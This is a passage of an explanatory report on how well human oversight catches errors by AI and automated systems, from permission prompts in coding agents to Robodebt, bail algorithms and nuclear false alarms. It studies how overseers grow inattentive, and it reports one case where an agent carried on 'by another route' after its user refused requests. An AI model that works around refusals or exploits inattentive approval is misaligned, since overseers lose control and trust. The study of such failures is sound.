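People who had used the AI kept making its errors after it was gone. In Experiment 3, their error rate hardly fell even though the screen told them the AI was off. Volunteers who worked alone first also started making the same errors once the advice appeared. Although 81% of participants in Experiment 3 detected mistakes in the AI's advice, noticing them wasn't enough to prevent the errors.

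One possible explanation is that people needed time to start looking carefully again. Another is that they had learned the AI's faulty rule. Some evidence for the second comes from new images split exactly 50–50, which had no correct answer. In Experiment 2, former AI users classified 2.9 of the five such images in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 2.2 for people who had never had its help.

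Because Vicente and Matute assigned people to groups at random, they can show that the AI caused the errors, which Budzyń and colleagues can't. But Vicente and Matute ran the second phase in the same session as the first, so their results don't support their broader claim that the AI's influence is long-term. Their volunteers had also learned the task only minutes earlier, and a radiologist with 20 years of practice might be harder to mislead.

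If the effect does last, it makes a human check less independent. Suppose an agency asks its most experienced caseworkers to audit the software they have used for years. They may now make errors on the same cases as the software, so an audit that found few disagreements could be mistaken for evidence that the software is accurate.

### Approving an agent's requests

People who supervise AI agents can lose attention much faster than they lose skill. An agent may ask for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. The approval rate was 93% earlier that year, according to *The human in the loop illusion* in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber.

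A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove poor checking, because most of these requests are probably harmless. Suppose five requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse those five and approve 99.5%. A worse reviewer might refuse 30 harmless requests and approve all five dangerous ones, for a lower approval rate of 97%. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it presents to them, so they don't accept everything by reflex.

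To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and they might have been more careful with their own files. Some of the decline may also reflect who was being tested, since people who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth sooner. Still, 13.6% is so low that inattention must have been common.

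In the earlier cost model, suppose that 1% of commands are dangerous and that reviewers wrongly refuse 2% of the rest. With a detection rate of 17%, the check is worthwhile if a dangerous command does at least 12 times as much harm as a needless refusal. With a rate of 5%, the command has to do about 40 times as much harm. Losing a company's database would easily be that harmful, so even a very inattentive reviewer could be worth having there, although at the 5% rate 19 out of 20 dangerous commands would still get through.

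People also approve too much for reasons other than fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. These reports can't show how often review fails, because people don't report the cases where it works.

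Reducing the number of requests may not be enough either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants decided in advance which kinds of action an agent could take freely, which it had to ask about, and which it could never take. These participants saw fewer requests for actions beyond the task than people using other designs, but approved more of them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, they had personally approved 133.

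Refusing can also be frustrating. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. They couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set. The study suggests that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work, and not necessarily because they trust the agent more.

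### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe a process that could reinforce itself:

1. An agent does the work in which its user would otherwise have practised the judgement needed to check it.
2. The user can't follow everything the agent does, so they rely on shortcuts. Developers may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.
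3. Developers of AI systems use people's approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate the next version. If tired users approve anything that sounds confident, training rewards confident explanations that are easy to skim.
4. The next version's output is then even easier to approve without reading.

This can happen without anyone intending it, but it depends on companies treating approvals as evidence of quality. Mitchell and colleagues present the full loop as a possibility, not as something they have observed.

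The earlier steps have more support, but much of it concerns people who use AI for their own tasks. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people were losing practice at writing, which could happen whether or not they checked the result. Skill may therefore erode because people delegate the work, not because they oversee it. If so, an overseer who regularly did some of the work unaided might avoid much of the damage.

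Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. An overseer's task may therefore get harder even if their skills don't decline.

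There is some evidence, however, that people do adapt. An Anthropic study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also approve everything automatically more often. They do so in over 40% of sessions, according to Resilient Cyber, compared with about 20% for new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

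Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with people no longer approving each action but watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. In the terms used here, they move from being in the loop to being on it. If that is right, some people who click through requests are watching the agent rather than reading them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that those who watch and interrupt an agent read its requests less closely.

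This counts against the idea that experience simply makes people passive, but a higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users catch a larger share of errors. They may set harder tasks, on which the agent makes more errors. If an agent went wrong in 10% of a beginner's turns and 18% of an expert's, and each user stopped half of those errors, their interruption rates would be 5% and 9%. People also interrupt to add information. Users who found the agent frustrating may have given up before they became experienced, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

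The change also suits some tasks better than others. Someone who watches an agent rewrite a program can stop it after an hour and restore the old version. If the agent deletes a database or sends a payment, the action may be over before the user has read what it was doing. Researchers could make a better comparison by planting the same errors, some reversible and some not, in agents' work supervised by new and experienced users, and counting how many each group stopped in time.

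## Records from welfare, health care and courts

An approval log doesn't record which recommendations were wrong, but researchers have found other ways to learn this for a few systems in everyday use. In an American child-welfare office, a software fault produced a set of wrong risk scores. Hospital specialists re-read scans on which a radiologist and an AI had disagreed. In a city court where defendants are assigned to judges almost at random, economists estimated what would have happened if the judges had followed an algorithm.

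These records cover real decisions over months or years, but they usually leave out some of the outcomes. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that a court can learn whether a defendant would commit a crime before trial only if a judge releases them.

### Screeners who saw past faulty scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced software to help its child-welfare hotline staff decide whether to send a social worker to investigate a call. The software scores each call from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will be placed outside the home or that someone will call about the child again. If the placement score is 18 or more, the software marks an investigation as mandatory, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the call without one.

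A fault made some database queries return zeros, so the screen sometimes displayed a different score from the one the software should have calculated. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done. For calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they found:

| Displayed score | Calls that staff sent for investigation | Investigations that led to services for the family |
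|---|---|---|
| Too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| Correct or too high | around 30% | 15% |

Staff investigated the underrated cases about twice as often as the other group, and the social workers who visited were much more likely to decide that the families in those cases needed help. Software acting alone would have used the faulty scores and treated both groups alike, as would staff who followed the scores on the screen.

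Staff were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all calls that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong flags, but also up to a third of the correct ones. Some of those correct flags may have been reasonable to override, since a high-risk family might already have had a recent investigation. The study also counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the model should have displayed, and the model itself could be wrong about a child.

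De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the check worked as well as it did. The fault affected the score but not the county's underlying records. Staff could still open those records and also had the information from the call, so their check was partly independent of the software. They had also learned the job before the score was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the software arrived would do as well, much as Bainbridge worried about the second generation of plant operators. The data end in December 2017, which is too early to tell.

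The software seems to have helped too. Staff investigated about 45% of calls both before and after they started using it, but the share of investigations that led to new services rose from 18% to 21%.

### Radiologists and the 2% figure

At Northwell Health, an American hospital system, radiologists agreed with an AI tool on 97.8% of 32,501 scans over 18 months (Iversen, 2026, *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*). The tool, made by the company Aidoc, looks for pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots in the arteries of the lungs. Specialists re-read the scans on which the tool and the radiologist disagreed, and sided with the radiologist 88.7% of the time. In June 2026, the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cited a study with matching figures, and described the radiologists as overriding the tool.

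The published percentages imply roughly these numbers of scans:

| Who reported a clot | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 160 | 30 |
| Only the radiologist | 470 | 50 |

Radiologists were therefore right in about 630 disagreements and wrong in about 80. Disagreeing with the AI did more good than harm unless a wrong disagreement did nearly eight times as much harm as a right one did good. Most of the benefit came from the 470 clots the AI had missed. Nobody would have found those clots if the hospitals had asked radiologists to look only at the scans the AI flagged. This is evidence for having people read every scan and not just confirm alerts.

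The study can't provide a detection rate, because the specialists re-read only the disagreements. If the AI and the radiologist both missed a clot, the scan counted as agreement, so the specialists could confirm only AI errors that a radiologist had already caught. The result also seems to have changed during the research. An earlier conference report, AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, reported that the AI was right in 23% of disagreements, about twice the later figure.

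Another study, *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, found nearly the opposite. It compared a similar AI tool's output on scans from 3,316 patients with the original radiology reports. Of 717 patients with clots, the radiologists had missed 60 and the AI missed 23. The AI also raised two false alarms, compared with the radiologists' nine. But they mostly missed clots in different patients, so a radiologist who used the AI and judged every disagreement correctly could have done better than either. Whether a person should usually overrule the AI depends on the tool and the hospital, and the Forum's figure comes from one tool at one hospital.

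How often radiologists disagree with a tool can also change as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for clots at a large academic health system, before and after it introduced an AI tool. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, where the rate stabilised. They might have learned when to trust the tool, or started checking it less carefully. If 12 of every 100 alerts are false, radiologists who reject 12 may be making no mistakes, but if 30 are false, at least 18 now get through. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring, though many other things affect them.

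Individual radiologists also varied widely around this average. After years of use, some rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them. Those who looked at a moderate share of its alerts agreed with it most often, at 91%. Those who looked at very few and those who looked at many both agreed 81% of the time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who looked at very few alerts were bypassing the tool, while those who looked at many were examining its findings closely.

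### Bail judges who override an algorithm

The least favourable evidence on overrides comes from bail hearings in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. Judges can override it for any reason. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), they overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

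Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether these overrides were right. A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again. Suppose also that only 12 would have done so if the court had released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. The judge's overrides then made the decisions less accurate, regardless of how many people should be released.

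Some of the 80 whom the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if free. Angelova and colleagues addressed this using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release many of the kinds of people whom strict judges detain, so the lenient judges' records help show how such people behave when released. Without this method, the same records are compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

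Across 37,855 cases, an estimated 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They made better use of information it didn't have, such as a warning from a court officer that the defendant might threaten a witness. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also reacted to unrelated events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants dropped by up to about 12 percentage points.

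It would be hard to pick out the better judges in advance. The Forum's article argues that good judgement about machines can improve with experience, but the better judges had about as many years on the bench as the others. Their political affiliations were also similar, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The city's procedure may also have made it hard for judges to add much. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. They had mostly the algorithm's inputs and a few extra lines, whereas the child-welfare staff had a call from someone worried about a child.

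The result may not apply to other algorithms either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised trial of such a tool in a real court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their error rates didn't differ significantly from those of judges who never saw them. In an analysis of the same tool, its recommendations alone were unnecessarily harsh and misclassified more people than the judges did, so removing the judge would have made that court's decisions worse.

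### Kentucky, with the judge and without

A 2011 Kentucky law required a risk assessment in every bail decision. Supporters expected many more low-risk people to go home before trial. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied more than one million criminal cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* and found that judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released increased only a little. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the tool, the rate would have risen by 37 percentage points instead of four.

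Even the change in how judges set bail faded. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail at first rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of this gain had disappeared by early 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar decline in the influence of a sentencing tool in Virginia. Long use of a machine therefore doesn't always make people defer to it, although the radiologists did come to defer more to theirs.

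Incentives may be part of the reason. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public anger, while a judge who detains a harmless person usually doesn't. Albright, an economist, used a natural experiment in which Kentucky judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright interprets this as a sign that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for a mistake. If so, some judges followed the tool because it protected them from blame, not because it changed their view of the risk.

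The judges who ignored the tool weren't simply mistaken, because missed court dates and crime before trial both increased when more people went free. An algorithm can't settle how many such incidents are acceptable in return for fewer people in jail, because that is a question of values.

Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky also took the judge out of some cases altogether. It automatically released people arrested for certain minor, non-violent offences if they had low risk scores, with no bail to pay. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, compared them with people in the same counties who still went before a judge:

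- They spent 42% fewer hours in detention.
- The share who missed a court date rose by 3.3 percentage points.
- Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance.

For every additional missed court date, the group as a whole spent 26 fewer days in jail. Most people would probably consider that worthwhile, but the programme also abolished bail for this group, so not all of the effect came from removing human review. The state had chosen cases in which a mistake would usually do little damage, and left the rest to judges. The automatic decision was in the defendant's favour.

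### Claims that doctors rejected in bulk

Oversight can fail because a reviewer misses errors, or because superiors want the result the system produces. To tell a failure of attention from a failure of policy, it helps to ask whether a more careful reviewer with the same instructions would have changed the outcome.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna would cover for it. Doctors could then reject mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

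Cigna replied that the software was simple sorting technology, not AI. It said the process applied to common, low-cost procedures and helped pay doctors faster. It also said the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care.

The reply matters for judging how much harm a wrong refusal did, since a patient who has had a test is better off than one who never gets it. But the patient may then have to pay for the test, and the reply isn't evidence that a doctor had judged whether it was necessary. We also can't tell from the average of 1.2 seconds how many refusals were wrong. If the list was accurate, most may have been correct. Few would have been checked through appeals, since Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

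A slower doctor might have caught some errors, but the main fault was in the policy, which let doctors approve refusals without reading the files. Telling the doctors to concentrate harder would have achieved little unless the company also gave them fewer claims and expected them to read each file.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government pursued hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients for debts that many of them didn't owe. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

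The debts came from a simple calculation. Australian benefits depend on what someone earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually gave only their total pay for the year. The scheme divided that total by 26 and treated the answer as the person's income in every fortnight. To see the effect, suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses their job and claims 500 dollars a fortnight for the other half:

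| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | 2,000 dollars | 0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | 1,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| Benefit actually due | none | 500 dollars |
| Benefit due on the average, if it falls by 50 cents per dollar earned | none | 0 |

The person reported their income correctly and owes nothing, but the calculation would produce a debt of 13 × 500 = 6,500 dollars. Averaging is safe only for people with steady earnings, and many people who claim benefits have irregular work.

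For years, the welfare department had compared tax and benefit records and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Officers looked into about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and could ask an employer for the missing details. Once the online system was running in 2016, it sent up to 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes payslips from several years earlier. If they didn't answer or couldn't find the payslips, the system used the average.

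Many people saw the problem. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that debts based on averaging would not be consistent with the law. The proposal went to Cabinet without that warning. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the cases, complained to the head of the department in 2017. The same year, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, began ruling that averaged debts had no legal basis. The department neither appealed against these rulings nor changed the scheme. In 2018 a private law firm gave similar advice, which officials left in draft. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

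Removing the officers' inquiries did damage, because a phone call to an employer would have exposed many false debts. But putting a person back in the loop would not have fixed the scheme by itself. In its first year, before the online system started, staff raised averaged debts by hand. An officer told to use the average would have reached the same wrong figure as the computer, however carefully they worked. Taylor and Carney paid attention and were right, but neither had the power to stop the scheme. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had epistemic access and fitting intentions but too little causal power.

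In 2021, the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about 1.73 billion Australian dollars, claimed from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of 751 million. The government refunded the money, paid 112 million in compensation, and agreed in 2025 to pay another 475 million. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

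Robodebt came close to serving no one. Claimants suffered, and the state, which had expected to save billions, lost over half a billion dollars by the Commission's account, even before the 2025 settlement. However, the state would have gained at the claimants' expense if courts and campaigners had not forced it to return the money. Ministers could also announce savings and appear tough on welfare for several years before the costs arrived. The scheme may therefore have served some of the people in charge for a while, which helps explain why warnings from below had so little effect.

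### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used its MiDAS software to compare claims with employers' records and accuse people of fraud. One of the software's methods spread a worker's earnings evenly across the weeks of a quarter, a mistake similar to Robodebt's later averaging across a year. The system sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as an admission. Penalties reached four times the disputed benefit, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect them.

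The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of about 22,000 findings by the software alone had put the error rate even higher, at 93%.

The error rates after review count only the findings that staff left in place, so halving the rate meant catching far more than half of the errors. Suppose staff received 100 findings like those in the first row, 85 of them wrong, and kept all 15 correct ones. To reach an error rate of 44%, they would have had to remove about 73 of the 85 errors, or 86%. When a system makes this many errors, even a very good overseer can leave an unacceptable share of wrong findings.

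It is not known whether staff were that effective, because their cases may have differed from the start and "some involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a single click. But human involvement did not guarantee a fair decision, since staff took part in nearly 10,000 false findings of fraud. The agency's rules were partly to blame, because even a conscientious employee who had to treat an unanswered letter as proof of fraud would have accused innocent people. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

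### An AI list of contracts to cancel

In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by the Trump administration, used a language model to look for contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) reports that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer on the team, wrote a program that gave the model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and prompted it to assess whether the department could do without the contract. The model marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". It also made basic factual errors, such as valuing about 1,100 contracts at 34 million dollars each when some were worth only thousands.

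People were supposed to check the list. The department said in March 2025 that career staff and senior leaders had reviewed contracts at several levels before it cancelled them. Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." ProPublica nonetheless found at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research.

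If staff cancelled only a small share of the flagged contracts, they may have rejected much of the model's advice. That would support human review, but it wouldn't show that they kept the right contracts or that they cancelled the others because of the AI. Checking this would require examining a sample of the decisions, including contracts the model never flagged. The reviewers also worked under leaders who wanted to cut spending. A reviewer could correct a false price and still have to decide whether research counted as essential, and their leaders' instructions may have influenced that decision more than the model's output did.

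## Cases from nuclear warning, air defence and recent wars

There are too few military cases, and too much of the evidence is secret, to calculate a detection rate as researchers did for radiologists. But the cases show what people did when a machine was wrong, or when it was right and they misread it. The quality of the evidence varies. Official inquiries examined the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the destruction of an airliner in 1988 and the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003, but Stanislav Petrov's story depends largely on his own account, and most of what the public knows about the recent cases comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

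### Three false warnings of nuclear attack

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed a large Soviet missile attack. So did screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Meanwhile, officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a launch, and concluded within about six minutes that the warning was false. Data for a simulated attack had got into the live warning computer.

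On June 3, 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the Pentagon's screens showed different numbers, and NORAD's own showed no attack, so the officers on duty soon decided that the equipment was malfunctioning. The same thing happened three days later. Engineers traced both alarms to a faulty 46-cent computer chip in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. These messages normally had zeros in the space for the number of missiles, and the chip sometimes turned a zero into a two.

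Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that one of these alarms almost reached the president (accounts differ on which one). An aide phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to tell him that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say it was 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was about to call the president when the aide phoned a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing.

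Petrov was the duty officer in a Soviet bunker south of Moscow on the night of September 26, 1983. A satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. The missiles would have needed about half an hour to arrive, and Petrov's superiors would have wanted most of that time, so he had only a few minutes to judge the warning. He knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar had detected nothing, although it couldn't yet have seen missiles that far away.

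Petrov reported a malfunction. In later interviews he put his confidence at about fifty-fifty, and said he knew he was right only when 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, describes Petrov as deciding not to alert his superiors. By his own account, Petrov did telephone headquarters but told them the alarm was false, which left his superiors free to question him or make their own checks.

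If either country had connected its missiles to a single warning computer, the missiles would probably have launched in all of these cases. But a more careful automatic system could have required satellites and radar to agree before launching. That rule would have prevented a launch in 1983, when radar never confirmed the satellite warning, and in 1980, when NORAD's own data showed no attack. It might have failed in 1979, because a realistic exercise would presumably simulate the radar reports too, and a program that read everything from the same contaminated computer could have found that they agreed with the satellite data. The officers learned that the warning was false by contacting the stations directly.

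While they checked, the officers also took only steps they could reverse, such as starting engines. Even these carried some risk, because the other side could see some of them. Five days after the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain about it.

### Why near misses are a biased sample

People stopped every one of these false alarms, but the record would look perfect whether they were very reliable or only lucky. If they had failed to stop one, it would have been recorded as the start of a nuclear war rather than as a near miss, and perhaps nobody would be compiling lists of near misses.

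To see the effect, imagine three groups of 1,000 worlds. Each world has four serious false alarms, but the groups differ in how likely an alarm is to lead to war:

| Chance that each alarm leads to war | Worlds without a nuclear war after four alarms | Alarms that people stopped, in those worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 815 | 4 out of 4 |
| 20% | 410 | 4 out of 4 |
| 50% | 63 | 4 out of 4 |

A historian in any of the peaceful worlds would find the same record. If they started with no idea which group their world belonged to, the peace would let them be about 95% confident that it wasn't the most dangerous one. But the same evidence would favour a risk of 5% over one of 20% by only two to one, even though the second risk is four times as high. Some philosophers doubt that we can infer even this much from survival, because nobody can observe a world in which they didn't survive. That objection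 is weaker here, since many people would probably have lived through a nuclear war in 1983.

Near misses also become famous when one person seems to have decided the outcome, but most false alarms end before anyone faces a hard decision. An October 1980 report to the US Senate counted about 150 serious false alarms in 18 months, only four of which led to a higher state of alert for bombers or missiles.

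Petrov was one of several barriers to a Soviet launch and had no authority to order one. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, his superiors could still have waited for radar confirmation, and the country's leaders would still have had to order an attack. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that neither superpower would have used nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system. Russia had an interest in saying so. The later barriers might also have been weak that month, because relations with Washington were very bad and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

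If half of the officers who might have been on duty would have passed the warning on, and the later barriers would then all have failed one time in 50, the chance of war was 1 in 100 before Petrov acted. Removing that risk would still be an extraordinary service, but it doesn't mean that there would have been a war without him. Petrov thought that his colleagues, professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, would have raised the alarm. If he was right, human involvement helped that night partly because of who was on duty.

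The record of air defence cases is biased the other way, towards failures. Governments hold inquiries when a crew destroys the wrong aircraft, but seldom when a crew correctly holds fire on an ambiguous radar contact. The two cases below are therefore a poor measure of how often people fail, just as the nuclear alarms are a poor measure of how often they succeed.

### An airliner and a correct radar

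On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and fighters, and flew towards the ship. Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was an Iranian fighter descending towards them. He decided to fire a little under four minutes after learning of the possible threat. The ship's missiles killed all 290 people on the airliner.

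The ship carried AEGIS, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles. Kahn and colleagues conclude that AEGIS worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The crew misread or overlooked this information. They were under great stress, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. The Navy's inquiry concluded that some crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

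Accurate data can still be hard to use. The large displays in front of the captain did not show the plane's height, and someone had to compare successive readings to tell whether it was climbing. One operator picked up a military identification code, probably from a fighter on the ground at the airport, and linked it with the airliner. Later analysts have suggested that track numbers may also have caused confusion. The network connecting the American ships gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a Navy plane that was descending far away. Anyone who asked about the old number would have heard, correctly, that the aircraft was losing height.

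At least one officer on the Vincennes warned that the plane might be a commercial flight. The commander of the Sides, an American frigate nearby, saw the aircraft on radar and judged it was no threat. So it was possible to judge the plane correctly, but the captain of the Vincennes had to decide in the middle of a battle, relying on what his crew told him.

AEGIS can also fire by itself at anything that meets conditions the crew set beforehand. If those conditions had required a target to be descending towards the ship, the airliner would probably have survived, because the radar correctly showed it climbing. If they had covered any unidentified aircraft that came within a certain distance, the result would have been the same or worse. Removing people from the final decision would have made the outcome depend on their earlier decisions.

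The captain's fear of waiting too long was reasonable. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, with two missiles. The Stark's crew did not fire at the missiles or the jet, and 37 sailors died. A rule to hold fire whenever in doubt would have saved Flight 655, but it would also have exposed crews to attacks like the one on the Stark.

### Friendly aircraft that looked like missiles

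During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews used the ground-based Patriot system to shoot down Iraqi missiles. On March 23, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado bomber, killing both crew members. On April 2, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, killing its pilot.

In the first case, the system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and therefore as a threat to the battery itself. The plane's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was apparently not working. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. They fired, but the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

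In the second case, the system misidentified the fighter as a ballistic missile. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the friendly-fire incidents, the Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft. In the Tornado case, at least, an automatic system without that person would almost certainly have fired at the same target. The crew formally made the decision, but had neither the time nor the training to decide differently from the machine.

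The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and technical failures, including the system's software, displays and operating rules. It also noted that the war was very different from the one the rules were designed for. The Iraqis launched nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriots defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would give about four false warnings alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be about friendly aircraft. Many sorties never came near a Patriot, so the true share may have been lower. But a crew who had learned that the system was almost always right could easily underestimate how often its warnings were wrong.

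The Patriot's reputation was also better than its record. Kahn and colleagues suggest that success in the Gulf War of 1991 encouraged the crews of 2003 to trust the system. Yet in 1992, congressional auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of the Patriot's engagements in that war. It may have succeeded more often, but the evidence didn't justify the trust that later crews placed in it.

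### The Army's way and the Navy's

AEGIS and the Patriot can do much the same things. Both can identify aircraft, rank threats and fire without human input while a person watches and can stop them. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services used them, to find out what an organisation contributes to automation bias:

| | Army, with the Patriot | Navy, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Who usually takes the lead | The machine. Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | People. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, even when the system could do it alone |
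| Training | Critics said it relied on rote drills more than on judgement | A 1991 manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe could fail |
| The best-known error | Crews accepted a wrong identification | A crew misread correct data |

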